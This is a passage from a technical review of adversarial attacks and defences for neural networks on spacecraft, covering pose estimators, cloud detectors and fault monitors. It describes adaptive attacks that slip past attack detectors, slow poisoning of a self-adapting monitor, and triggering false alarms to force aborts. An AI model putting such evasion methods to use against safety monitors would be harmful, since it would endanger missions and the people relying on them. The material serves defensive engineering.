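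Tools made for classifiers also need changes to suit navigation. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) adapts AutoAttack to a camera-based landing system. It keeps only the projected-gradient part, because another component looks for a boundary between classes, which a pose estimate does not have. It searches directly for the largest position error and counts a failure when that error exceeds a safety limit. Its perturbations represent camera movement, so the study complements tests that alter pixels.

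A detector also needs tests on attack types absent from its training and on transferred attacks, which the tester computes on a substitute model, as an outsider would. Transferred attacks are worth running even after a white-box test, because if they do more damage, that suggests the white-box attack missed the worst images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image models and found that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transferred better to other models, so a test that uses only ordinary substitutes may be too easy.

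The adaptive attack is the most important test of a detector, and its result depends on how engineers score it. They should use clean approaches to set the alarm threshold at a false-alarm rate the mission can accept, and keep that threshold fixed during the attacks. They should then judge the detector by the share of attacked approaches in which the vehicle misses its target with no alarm in time.

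In a hypothetical test, FGSM makes the vehicle miss in 38 of 120 approaches, and the detector catches 37 of those misses in time. An adaptive attack causes only 20 misses, because the attacker accepts less damage to stay hidden, but the detector catches just 5. The adaptive attack looks weaker if engineers count all misses, yet it produces 15 undetected misses instead of 1. An average over many attacks would partly hide this difference. *Auto-ART* describes two common assumptions that the research literature contradicts: that averages approximate worst cases, and that passing a fixed set of attacks shows a model is safe.

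The table compares four space studies with these requirements.

| Part of the test | Rendezvous detector (Wang and colleagues) | Landing detector (Wang and Aouf) | Hardened radar networks (Wickramasinghe and colleagues) | Cloud detector with more bands (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | White-box, five values of ε | White-box, five values of ε | White-box, ε = 8/255 | White-box, limited to real paints |
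| Attack stronger than FGSM | No | No | 20-step PGD | Optimised pattern |
| Attack type absent from training | No | No | None reported | Not trained on attacks |
| Transferred attack | No | No | None reported | None reported |
| Attack that takes the defence into account | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Errors on clean inputs given separately | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closed-loop outcome | Only without the detector | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply |

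The hardening studies test against informed attackers better, partly because their defences are easier to test. Adversarial training changes only the network's weights, so a PGD attack on the trained network already takes the defence into account. Du and colleagues likewise designed a new painted pattern for each modified cloud detector. When the defence is a separate detector, the tester has to build an attack that fools both the original network and the detector, which neither detector study did.

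The projector experiment in ESA's project came closest to an unfamiliar attack, although the projected pattern was still an FGSM perturbation.

### Local robustness

Even a thorough test of a defence shows only that it withstood the attacks tried. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) therefore distinguishes empirical defences, whose strength engineers can only measure by testing, from provable ones, which come with a mathematical guarantee but often take too much computation to be practical.

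The usual guarantee is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Here i runs over all the input values, such as pixels. A pose estimate almost always changes a little, so a pose network needs a tolerance, τ:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ τ for every such x′

Either statement covers every possible perturbation within ε, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Neither requires f(x) to be correct.

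A tiny network shows how a proof works and why it becomes difficult. The inputs a and b are both 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. One hidden unit computes a − b, another computes b − a, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The network's output is the sum of the two units. An engineer wants to prove that this output stays below 0.3.

The quick method follows the range of possible values through the network. Both differences lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each unit's result lies between 0 and 0.2. The method therefore bounds the output between 0 and 0.4, which fails to prove the limit of 0.3. But the two units cannot both be positive, because one difference is the negative of the other. The output is the distance between a and b, which is at most 0.2, so the property holds.

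An exact method for proving robustness treats each unit as two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is not. Within any combination of cases, the network is linear and easy to solve. Two units give 4 combinations, 10 units give 1,024, and 1,000 units give about 10³⁰¹. Good solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, but because the number grows so quickly, exact proofs are best suited to small networks.

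### Proofs for a reaction-wheel monitor

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani et al., 2025) applies such a solver, Marabou, to a fault monitor for satellite reaction wheels. The team, from Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, wanted the monitor to run on the satellite and warn early of failing wheels. The monitor distinguishes normal behaviour from four kinds of anomaly, labelled A to D for confidentiality, each with three levels of urgency. On the validation data, it recognised 99.6% of the anomalies, and 97.1% of its warnings were correct.

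The monitor reads a wheel's speed and friction over time. Ordinary code estimates the friction, finds the moments when it jumps, and sorts the jumps by size into two histograms. One neural network classifies anomaly C from the first histogram, and another classifies anomaly D from the second. Each network has a single hidden layer of 10 units. Simple thresholds handle anomalies A and B.

Ideally, the team would have proved that noise in the sensor readings can't change the final classification. That was out of reach, because no tool they knew of could formally analyse the code that produces the histograms. They worked around it in three steps:

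1. They perturbed a recorded series 10 times and computed the histogram for each version.
2. They took the lowest and highest value in each bin as the input range for the network.
3. They asked Marabou whether any histogram within that range would receive a different class.

There are four classes (no anomaly and three levels of urgency), so each series needed three queries, one for each wrong class. Each query had 13 constraints on 60 variables. The study gives no running times but describes this size as well within Marabou's capacity. For networks this small and of this type, the solver always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

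In one example, the team added random noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude to a series from class C1, the least urgent form of anomaly C. Marabou found a histogram within the resulting range that the network labelled C2, so the network was not robust on that range. The satellite would still have reported anomaly C, but with the wrong urgency.

The team repeated the procedure for six kinds of perturbation: three types of random noise, a slow drift, missing data, and a change in the scale of the whole signal. They used only series that the monitor had classified correctly.

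Removing up to half the data points did little harm in most classes, and drift also had little effect. Changing the scale by more than 2% often changed the class the network assigned. Poisson noise was the most damaging of the random perturbations, and at high strength it could make the network miss up to 100% of anomalies. Results improved for every perturbation when the team checked only whether the network still reported an anomaly, regardless of urgency.

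These proofs are exact for the networks but not for the whole monitor. Ten perturbed copies may not include the most extreme histogram that the noise could produce. With 100 copies, the range became about 2% wider and the computation took about nine times as long, so the team kept to 10. The range can also contain histograms that no real perturbation would produce, so a counterexample may be harmless. The perturbations also do not represent an attacker, who could choose sensor readings that lead to a histogram outside the range.

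Longuet and colleagues also looked for larger regions in which the classification is certain, whatever series the histogram came from, and found them for three classes. One condition limits a weighted sum, calculated by multiplying each bin's height by its number and adding the results. The last column shows how many correctly classified examples fell outside the permitted range of this sum.

| Class | Weighted sum | Other conditions | Examples excluded |
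|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly C | 0.51 to 1 | Limits on each bin and on averages of 3 and 4 neighbouring bins | 4 (1.3%) |
| C1 | 1.32 to 1.83 | Limits on each bin | 30 (11%) |
| C3 | 2.56 to 4.29 | Limits on each bin | None |

The team found no such region for C2 or for any class of anomaly D. Where a region exists, the proof does not depend on sampled noise. A satellite could check the conditions with a few lines of code and treat a classification as guaranteed only when the histogram meets them. The guarantee covers only the network's output, so a falsified histogram could still meet the conditions and receive the wrong diagnosis.

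### Certificates for larger networks

Certified training makes a network's robustness easier to prove. It follows ranges through the network during training, as in the small example above, and adds a penalty to the loss when the output ranges are wide. This favours weights for which the quick method gives tight limits. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that certified training restricts the choice of network design and needs time and memory that grow with the model, making it infeasible for complex models or high-dimensional data. The rendezvous network has more than a million input values.

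Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. Instead of classifying an image once, the program classifies many copies of it, each with different random noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the next most common has p₂, no perturbation shorter than r can change the result:

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The program estimates p₁ and p₂ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

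The guarantee is weaker for large images because the length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. For σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, r = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58. In a grey image of 480 × 270 pixels, changing every pixel by ε gives a perturbation of length 360ε, so the certificate covers ε up to 0.58/360 ≈ 0.0016, less than half of one grey level. Covering ε = 0.01 with the same probabilities would need σ ≈ 1.5, more than the whole range from black to white, and no network could recognise a satellite through that much noise. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* also notes that certified distances are typically smaller than changes that are already too faint to see.

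Painted patterns are even harder to cover with a proof. The 100 × 100 pixel pattern that Du and colleagues used has 413² = 170,569 possible positions in a 512 × 512 pixel scene, even without rotation. At each position, a proof would have to hold for every combination of 30,000 pixel values, across three spectral bands, that paint can produce. Cullen and colleagues add that the usual guarantees are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of an image, although ordinary camera movement causes both.

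Cullen and colleagues also conclude that certificates may at present provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate gives a distance from an image within which the classifier's answer stays the same, and an image that an attacker has already altered can have one too. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be useless, yet every image would have a certificate.

That criticism applies mainly to certificates computed in orbit, where nobody knows the right answer. Before launch, engineers can compute certificates on labelled images and count only the answers that are both correct and certified. The share that qualifies is a lower limit on accuracy for similar images, provided the attacker stays within the certified distance.

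### What space standards ask for

European space projects have guidance on machine learning but no binding test for adversarial robustness. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which brings together ESA, national agencies and industry, published its first such guidance, the *Machine learning handbook*, in November 2024. The handbook states that adversarial testing "can be considered per application", but leaves the details of attacks, tests and countermeasures out of scope. It sets no value of ε, no required attack and no pass mark.

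Some of the countermeasures the handbook lists are out of date. Besides adversarial training, it lists gradient masking and defensive distillation, an early way of retraining a network to resist attacks. *QShield* (2026) puts gradient masking in the same category as gradient obfuscation, the approach behind the seven defences that failed in the 2018 review. Cullen and colleagues cite defensive distillation as another defence that attackers later overcame. A team that chose either one could follow the handbook's advice and still have little protection against an informed attacker.

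The handbook describes formal proof of robustness as an active area of research. It notes that such proofs become difficult for anything beyond simple models and can take more computing power than training. It recommends backing up proofs with tests on sampled inputs and weighing them against a "safety cage", a set of rules that stops a bad output from causing a catastrophe.

The handbook does not cover the most critical software, which ECSS puts in category A. Software belongs in this category if its failure could have catastrophic consequences, such as loss of life, and nothing else compensates for that failure. A network that alone steered a cargo vehicle towards a crewed station would probably be in category A. With an adequate independent backup, the same network could fall into category B, which the handbook covers.

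An attack detector may not count as that backup. The handbook recommends against using one machine-learning component to compensate for another, because both could fail from the same cause. The rendezvous and landing detectors are both neural networks. Each also reads features from inside the network it protects, so a fault in that network could affect the detector too.

When the handbook appeared, other space agencies had no finalised standards for qualifying AI either, so each project had to define its own standards. ECSS's *Space engineering* list still shows the handbook's first edition. Under a 2025 contract, ESA is working with KP Labs and Airbus on a framework for verifying machine learning. ESA hopes the framework will extend the handbook and lead to an industry-wide standard. The partners will test it on telemetry faults, camera navigation and Earth observation. The project's public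 description does not mention adversarial attacks.

Thales Alenia Space (2025) analysed where ECSS standards fall short for machine learning. The company proposes that teams build a structured argument for a system's safety and state how confident they are in each part. Adversarial tests and proofs could serve as evidence in this argument, but it would be only as strong as the attacks used in the tests.

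Aviation standards are becoming more specific. Longuet and colleagues point to a draft, ED-324/ARP6983, that includes local robustness under the name "stability". European Union law is broader but less specific. *Auto-ART* notes that Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and names adversarial examples, data poisoning and model poisoning, but does not specify how to test for them. Many onboard networks, such as cloud filters, would probably not count as high-risk.

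## What flight hardware allows

Adversarial training requires extra computation on the ground, but adds computation in orbit only if it needs a larger network. A detector based on SHAP values adds computation for every frame and needs additional memory and power.

### Memory, time and power

CubeSats, small satellites built from 10-centimetre cubes, have very little memory or power. Capogrosso and Magno (2026) write in *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* that ready-made computers for CubeSats of one to three cubes often have only 16 to 64 megabytes of working memory and must run on an average of 2 to 8 watts. The table compares three networks that engineers have run on flight hardware or on chips of the same type.

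| Network | Processor | Size | Time per image or tile | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ-sat-1 cloud detector | Myriad 2 | 2.1 MB | 0.33 s | 1.8 W |
| Compact Earth-observation model | Myriad 2 | about 37 MB | 5.4 s | up to 7.3 W |
| Pose network with 840 million parameters | Jetson Orin NX | about 1,700 MB | 0.134 s | 32.0 W |
| The same, at a low-power setting | Jetson Orin NX | about 1,700 MB | 0.420 s | 10.8 W |

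The cloud detector's figures come from Capogrosso and Magno. The second row describes the model that Du and colleagues prepared for orbit in 2025, and the pose network is Church and Nikolian's. The sizes of the Du model and the pose network assume 16 bits per weight.

The copy of the cloud detector that Du and colleagues built and attacked in 2021 has 1,292,546 32-bit weights, which take up 4.93 megabytes. The limit on Φ-sat-1 was 5 megabytes, so a team would have had almost no room for a larger network for adversarial training. In *Deployment-Aligned Low-Precision Neural Architecture Search for Spaceborne Edge AI*, Thind, Katturu and colleagues (2026) designed a much smaller network, with 95,791 parameters, that marks the pixels belonging to ships. It runs on the Myriad X, a relative of the Myriad 2, and its weights take up about 0.2 megabytes at 16 bits.

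A network can need far more memory than its weights take up, because the processor also has to hold the image and the results of each layer. On a ground copy of the satellite's camera and computer, the compact Earth-observation model used about 630 megabytes, about 17 times the size of its weights.

Church and Nikolian's pose network would exceed a small satellite's power budget even at the low-power setting. The configuration they call their best has an average orientation error of 1.56 degrees under the sun lamp, but it needs twelve passes per image because three separately trained networks each process the image in four rotations. At 32 watts, the twelve passes take about 1.5 seconds, whereas a single pass takes 0.134 seconds and has an average error of 1.82 degrees. These timings exclude cropping the image and calculating the pose from the points the network finds. Modules from the same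 Jetson family flew on two payloads in 2026, but Church and Nikolian did not test theirs under radiation or at flight temperatures.

### The load from SHAP values

The rendezvous detector needs 9 × 1,000 SHAP values for every frame. DeepSHAP compares each frame with 1,000 background samples, so calculating the values directly takes about 9 million multiplications. For linear output layers, a shortcut that uses the samples' averages reduces this to 9,000.

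The detector's LSTM then reads the table. It has four sets of weights, each connecting 1,000 inputs and 100 memory values to 100 units:

4 × (1,000 + 100) × 100 = 440,000 weights

It uses all of them for each of the nine rows, which takes about 4 million multiplications. The layers after it add very little, so the whole detector needs between 4 and 13 million multiplications per frame. A single 7 × 7 filter in the pose network's first layer, applied at every pixel of a 744 × 480 colour image, needs about 52 million, and the network has many filters.

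Memory could be a tighter limit than computing time. The detector's weights take about 1.8 megabytes at 32 bits each. Storing the features of all 1,000 background samples would take another 4 megabytes, but their averages fit in 4 kilobytes.

The computing load is small only because the detector uses pooled features. To calculate SHAP values for individual pixels, DeepSHAP would have to work back through the entire network once for each background sample. If each pass took a tenth of a second, 1,000 samples would take at least 100 seconds per frame.

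These are estimates. Wang and colleagues write that using pooled features could meet the time limits, but their 2023 preprint gives no run time and names no processor. Measuring the run time on a flight-type chip would be worthwhile because such chips do not run every operation equally well. On the microcontroller that Capogrosso and Magno used, the software sends common operations such as convolutions to a neural accelerator and leaves custom ones to the main processor. The SHAP step would probably run on the main processor, and engineers would have to make the accelerator output the pooled features as well as the final pose.

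### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Capogrosso and Magno use the common 8-bit form, in which a whole number q between −128 and 127 represents a real value r:

r = S · (q − Z)

S is the step size and Z is the whole number that represents zero. Engineers choose both by running sample images through the network and noting the range of values that occur.

With S = 0.01 and Z = −128, the format covers values from 0 to 2.55. A feature of 0.837 is 83.7 steps above zero. The program rounds this to 84 and stores 84 − 128 = −44. Reading it back gives 0.01 × (−44 + 128) = 0.84, an error of 0.003. No value in the range changes by more than half a step, but anything above 2.55 becomes 2.55.

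An 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, so the 5-megabyte limit on Φ-sat-1 would allow about four times as many weights, enough for the larger network that adversarial training sometimes requires.

The loss of accuracy varies widely. Thind and colleagues converted their ship network from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a milder step than 8-bit conversion. On the Myriad X, the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 to 0.78. They then trained the network for ten more epochs while rounding its weights and layer outputs to 16 bits, as the chip would. This raised the score on the chip to 0.826, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

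The same conversion changed the compact Earth-observation model's scores on three tasks by at most 0.21 percentage points. This model has about 190 times as many weights as the ship network, which may explain the difference, since Thind and colleagues note that conversion often degrades smaller networks more. However, the tasks and chips also differed.

Capogrosso and Magno pruned three of four small image classifiers, then converted all four to 8-bit precision. Working memory fell by 90% on average, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 8.6 percentage points. The converted networks needed 3 to 30 milliseconds and at most 6.5 millijoules per image. They suit a CubeSat much better than the large pose network, which uses roughly 4 joules per pass.

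### Resistance to attack after conversion

Converting a network to 8 bits seems to leave it about as easy to attack as before. In the radar study by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, the conversion lowered one adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by only 0.3 points. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) found similarly small effects in ordinary networks that classify brain signals. Under 20-step PGD, one network's accuracy fell from 22.8% at 32 bits to 22.6% at 8 bits, and another's fell from 42.4% to 42.1%.

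They also found that attacks computed on the 32-bit version of the first network caused 99.4% of the accuracy loss that direct attacks on the 8-bit version caused. An attacker would therefore find a copy stolen from a developer's computer nearly as useful as the version in orbit. The team ran the 8-bit networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, where 95% to 98% of the predictions matched the simulation. Converting the networks to 8 bits made one 26% faster but slowed the other to about half its speed, because the chip still ran part of the second network at 32 bits and had to convert numbers back and forth.

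Some earlier researchers found 8-bit networks harder to attack, but *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this apparent advantage to attacks poorly suited to quantised networks. Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so this is another case of obfuscated gradients.

Ordinary disturbances may be a bigger problem for 4-bit networks. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that such networks kept their accuracy on clean images but lost much more of it on corrupted or unfamiliar ones. On a spacecraft, glare and sensor noise could have the same effect. Training can help with noise. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained with added noise tolerated it far better and kept that benefit after quantisation. However, noise tolerance is not evidence that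 a network resists attacks. Any proof of local robustness has to cover the quantised weights.

### A detector trained before conversion

A detector that learned from full-precision features may work less well after conversion, even if the pose network's estimates barely change. In the 8-bit example above, suppose an attack raises a feature from 0.800 on a clean image to 0.804. The program stores both values as 0.80, so that feature no longer shows the attack. The rendezvous detector uses 1,000 features, and others may still show it. But the loss would matter most at ε = 0.01, where the detector already missed the most attacks.

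Conversion also changes the features of clean images, because every earlier layer adds rounding errors. A detector trained without these changes could raise false alarms throughout the mission. None of the published tests of the rendezvous detector covers a quantised network.

Experiments with other explanation methods show that the effect of 8-bit conversion depends heavily on the network. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) compared explanations of five image classifiers before and after conversion, using Grad-CAM and LIME, which hides parts of an image and measures how the output changes. They reported similarity as a correlation, where 1 means that the highlighted areas match perfectly.

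| Network | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The networks remained accurate at 8 bits, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the changes in their explanations. The two networks with the least stable explanations are compact designs suited to satellites. The test images showed food and two-wheelers. The team converted only the weights to 8 bits, and rounding the features as well could change the explanations further.

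Training a network with simulated rounding may prevent most of this. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a network trained this way produced almost identical explanation maps before and after 8-bit conversion across 3,600 pairs, and only 240 of 964,920 predictions changed.

Engineers can avoid much of the risk for a SHAP detector by converting the pose network first, then recomputing the background averages and training the detector on features from the converted version. They could probably do this without flight hardware, because the compact Earth-observation model gave practically the same results on an emulator as on the ground copy of the satellite's computer.

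### Radiation

A single-event upset begins when a particle of radiation leaves a trail of electric charge in a chip. If enough charge collects in one memory cell, a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. The cell is undamaged, but the wrong value remains until the computer overwrites it.

Upsets are rare for any one bit. Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-NEureka*, cite a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit per day in low orbit. The 32-bit copy of the Φ-sat-1 cloud detector has 41.4 million bits, which gives:

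41,400,000 × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.02 upsets per day

Radiation would therefore flip one of the cloud detector's bits about every seven weeks. The pose network has 840 million parameters, or 13.4 billion bits at 16 bits each, so it would have nearly seven flips a day. In geostationary orbit the rate is roughly nine times as high in quiet periods, and an extreme solar event can raise it to 10⁻² flips per bit per day. At that rate, more than 400,000 of the cloud detector's bits would flip in a day. Rates differ between types of memory, so these figures are only rough estimates.

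The damage depends on which bit flips. The number 5 in 8-bit form is 00000101. Flipping the last bit gives 4, but flipping the first gives −123. With 32-bit numbers, a single flip can turn a weight of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could swamp every later calculation. An 8-bit weight cannot leave its fixed range, so quantisation limits the worst case. Many upsets hit memory that the network doesn't use. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* reports a 2026 neutron-beam test of a small network on a programmable chip. The test produced 492 flipped bits, but only about 4% of the memory held bits that the network needed.

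An upset can resemble an attack. A flipped bit in the memory that holds an image changes the network's input, and one in an early-layer weight of a pose network alters its features on every frame, even when the camera images are clean. A SHAP detector might well raise an alarm, because it learned only to separate clean inputs from attacked ones. An upset in the detector's own weights could make it raise false alarms or miss real attacks. Fault monitors have the same weakness. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) found that flipping critical bits could badly degrade a network that detects satellite faults.

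Attackers can also flip bits. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) points out that deliberate faults and radiation can both degrade a network without visible signs, and that either voids a guarantee proved on a development computer.

A spacecraft can distinguish a damaged network from a manipulated image by reloading the weights from a protected copy and running the same saved frame again. The error disappears if a flipped weight caused it and recurs if the image is adversarial. This test cannot show whether radiation or an intruder changed the weight. It also misses an upset in the saved image, although a single changed pixel looks very different from an FGSM pattern spread over the whole frame.

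Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to its input, not for damage to its weights, so it cannot replace protection against radiation. The traditional protection is to build three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. Ma and Bloom (2026) report in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* that this more than triples the chip area and power required. Error-correcting memory adds less overhead, storing extra bits to detect and correct single errors, but small satellites typically use commercial memory that lacks error correction.

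Tedeschi and colleagues designed an AI accelerator with protection that can be switched on and off. In the protected mode, two halves of the chip do the same calculation and repeat it if their results differ. Simulated faults spoiled 96% fewer runs in this mode, but the chip did 48% less work per second and 53% less per unit of energy. With the duplication switched off, the penalties were 5% and 11%. A spacecraft could use the protected mode for a rendezvous and the faster one for sorting cloudy images. If the large pose network ran on such a chip with the same 48% penalty, one pass would take about 0.26 seconds instead of 0.134.

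Ma and Bloom propose repairing damaged weights in software. They train a network so that each row of weights stays close to a combination of smooth wave patterns. When the network is in use, a program looks for weights that depart sharply from the pattern and estimates their proper values from the undamaged ones. In simulations on six tasks with numerical outputs, the networks could typically run 2.04 times as long between memory refreshes before their error rose by 5%, compared with 1.62 times for standard error-correcting memory. The method suits estimates of quantities such as distance, for which the usual remedy of cutting off extreme values can do harm, but Ma and Bloom tested it on small fully connected networks, not convolutional ones.

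Better hardware may ease these trade-offs. ESA and the chip company Axelera AI are working on radiation protection for a commercial AI chip, as SatNews reported in March 2026.

### Updates from the ground

A defence that was adequate at launch may need replacing when researchers publish a better attack. Capogrosso and Magno give typical CubeSat radio rates of up to 256 kilobits a second, with contacts of about ten minutes a few times a day. These rates are for sending data to Earth, and uploads are often slower. Even at the full rate, one contact could upload only about 19 megabytes.

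The ship network would fit easily, and the 32-bit copy of the cloud detector would take less than three minutes. The pose network would need nearly 90 contacts, or about three weeks at four a day.

Du and colleagues (2025) reduced this burden by compressing a 1.2-gigabyte model to 73 megabytes, or about half that at 16-bit precision. The main part of the model stays on the satellite, and operators send only a small additional network for each task. They retrained the cloud detector on the ground with images from the new camera, so this is an example of preparing updates for a satellite rather than learning in orbit.

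Church and Nikolian's training method could help in a similar way. They left the large network's original weights unchanged and trained additions equal to about 0.5% to 3% of the network's size. Sending only the additions would take one to three contacts. Nobody has shown that additions this small can harden a pose network against attack.

A new pose network also needs a new detector. Retraining changes what each of the 1,000 pooled features responds to, so the old detector's inputs would no longer have the same meaning. The new detector is only about 1.8 megabytes, but operators have to install it and the network at the same time.

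Existing security tools for CubeSats follow the same pattern. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (Fayyaz, Yang and El-Khatib, 2026) describes a detector for malicious messages on a satellite's internal network. Its developers train it on the ground and plan to keep it current with periodic software updates. It has passed tests on an engineering model, but there is no public confirmation that it has flown. The update channel needs protection too, because an intruder in the ground systems could use it to load an altered detector.

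### Learning in flight

Some satellites have already trained networks in orbit. Du and colleagues mention ION-SCV 004 and SONATE-2, which used data loaded before launch. Adversarial training on board would be harder because it needs more computation and new images would come without known poses.

A more ambitious proposal is a monitor that changes its own structure when it meets a new attack. Kaczmarek, in *Self-Organizing Resilience for Long-Term Threat Adaptation in Neuromorphic Space Systems*, presented preliminary simulations of one in February 2026. It is a spiking neural network, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values. The network adds or removes units to increase

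J = I(X;Y) − λ·C(W)

where I(X;Y) measures how much information about the sensor data X survives in the network's internal state Y, C(W) is the number of active connections, and λ sets the price of each connection. If the network represents some inputs poorly for long enough, it grows new units for them.

The test simulated telemetry from a space station near the Moon. An attacker slowly shifted the readings while keeping their short-term average and spread normal. The adaptive network grew about 50 units and settled within 35 to 55 minutes. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.72 ± 0.08, compared with 0.61 ± 0.09 for a fixed network. The ranges overlap, and the test covered only one kind of attack.

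The timing results are also inconsistent. The limit for one calculation was 1.5 milliseconds, but the adaptive network averaged 2.1 and the fixed one 3.5. The paper nevertheless states that neither the limit nor any control deadline was exceeded.

A network that learns in flight gives an attacker another way to manipulate it, because its inputs change how it behaves later. Suppose a temperature monitor raises an alarm when a reading is more than 2 degrees above its running average, and after each reading it moves the average 1% of the way towards the new value. An attacker who always reports 1.9 degrees above the average never triggers the alarm, but raises the average by 0.019 degrees each time. After 1,000 readings, the monitor treats a temperature 19 degrees too high as normal. A monitor with a fixed average would have raised an alarm as soon as the readings were more than 2 degrees above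 that average.

Kaczmarek's design includes safeguards against this kind of poisoning. The network tries each change on a separate copy first, keeps it only if false alarms, run time and energy stay within limits, and can return to an earlier version. In the simulation it reversed 23% of the attempted changes. It also considers a change only if two independent channels support it or the unusual data persist for 90 seconds. A slow attack lasts much longer than that, so it would pass without support from a second channel. Kaczmarek acknowledges that the safeguards limit the risk without removing it, and leaves tests against attackers who adapt to the system for future work.

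## What a spacecraft can do after an alarm

ESA's project on secure spacecraft guidance aimed both to detect attacks and to provide a defensive response. But ESA acknowledges in its summary that the team did not thoroughly examine what a spacecraft should do after detecting one, so mission designers still have to decide this.

### Five responses and their costs

| Response | Main cost | When it fails |
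|---|---|---|
| Discard the frame and coast | Growing position error | The attack lasts too long |
| Switch to another sensor | Extra mass and power | The attack reaches both sensors |
| Hold position | Fuel and time | No reliable position measurement remains |
| Abort the approach | Fuel and a repeated approach | The alarm comes too late |
| Enter safe mode | The mission stops until operators act | The vehicle is drifting towards its target |

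The least disruptive response is to discard the flagged frame. The guidance software then coasts, meaning it predicts the target's position from the last good estimate and the laws of orbital motion. Short gaps between images are routine. In *Leveraging neural network uncertainty in adaptive unscented Kalman Filter*, Cassinis, Park and colleagues (2023) gave their navigation system only one image every 30 seconds, about 8 metres from the target, to represent a slow onboard processor.

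Longer gaps are riskier because any error in the estimated speed accumulates. An error of 1 centimetre per second puts the estimated position off by 0.6 metres after a minute. If the error is along the flight path, the position is off by about 170 metres after a 95-minute orbit, because a small difference in speed also changes the orbit. In the rendezvous simulation by Wang and colleagues, the camera moved up to a metre per frame. At that speed, it could travel 15 metres without a usable image while coasting through a 15-frame attack, so a real vehicle would need to slow down first.

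A second sensor avoids this problem if the spacecraft carries one. Khalil and colleagues favour cameras partly because they use less power than radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Carrying either as a backup gives up part of that advantage.

The fuel needed to hold position depends on where the vehicle is. A short distance ahead of or behind the target on the same orbit, it needs very little. Directly below the target, it has to thrust continuously with an acceleration of

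a = 3·n²·x

where x is the vertical distance and n is the orbital rate, about 0.0011 radians per second in low orbit. At 30 metres this is roughly 0.0001 metres per second squared, so an hour of holding takes as much fuel as a speed change of 0.4 metres per second. The more serious difficulty is that holding position requires measuring it. If the attacked camera is the only source, the attacker can still move the vehicle.

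An abort moves the vehicle onto a path that stays clear of the target even if the thrusters then remain off. The software has to choose the direction of the burn using an estimate that the attack has not yet affected. Safe mode suits a satellite sorting images far from any other object. During a rendezvous, safe mode alone is dangerous because the vehicle keeps drifting, so an abort should come first.

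Safe mode also depends on sensors. A satellite in safe mode typically needs to know the Sun's direction to point its solar panels, so a laser that caused false readings in its sun sensor could interfere with safe mode.

A lander has fewer choices because Mars's gravity adds 3.7 metres per second to its speed every second that the engines do not oppose it, so another sensor has to be ready to take over at once. A cloud filter has the easiest fallback, since the satellite can keep a suspect image for people on the ground to examine, though this uses storage and transmission time.

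### Setting off alarms on purpose

If a spacecraft aborts at the first alarm, an attacker can stop an approach by setting off the detector, without having to mislead the pose network. A crude, strong pattern sets off the detector more reliably than a subtle one. In the rendezvous tests, none of the attacks at ε = 0.01 made the vehicle miss its end point, but the detector caught most of the attacked frames at that level. An automatic abort would have allowed these attacks to stop the approaches. If a vehicle has fuel for only five approaches, five short disturbances could end its mission.

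An attacker could also trigger false alarms to force a switch to a backup sensor that is easier to deceive. The backup therefore needs its own checks, and the software should not accept its readings merely because the main sensor looks suspicious.

Requiring several alarms before an abort would reduce accidental ones. Suppose 1% of clean frames cause a false alarm and these errors are independent. The chance of at least three false alarms in five successive frames is about

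10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001

Over 2,500 frames, this rule would cause about 0.025 unnecessary aborts instead of 25, although the real benefit would be smaller because false alarms would cluster. The delay seems acceptable in the simulated rendezvous, where attacks lasting five frames caused only one miss in 30 runs.

The rule does not stop an attacker who keeps up the disturbance. A safer design would discard flagged frames from the first alarm onward, slow the approach if alarms continue, and abort when the growing position error could lead to a collision. A sustained attack could still force an abort, but a brief one would only make the spacecraft discard a few frames.

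### Checking a reading against predicted motion

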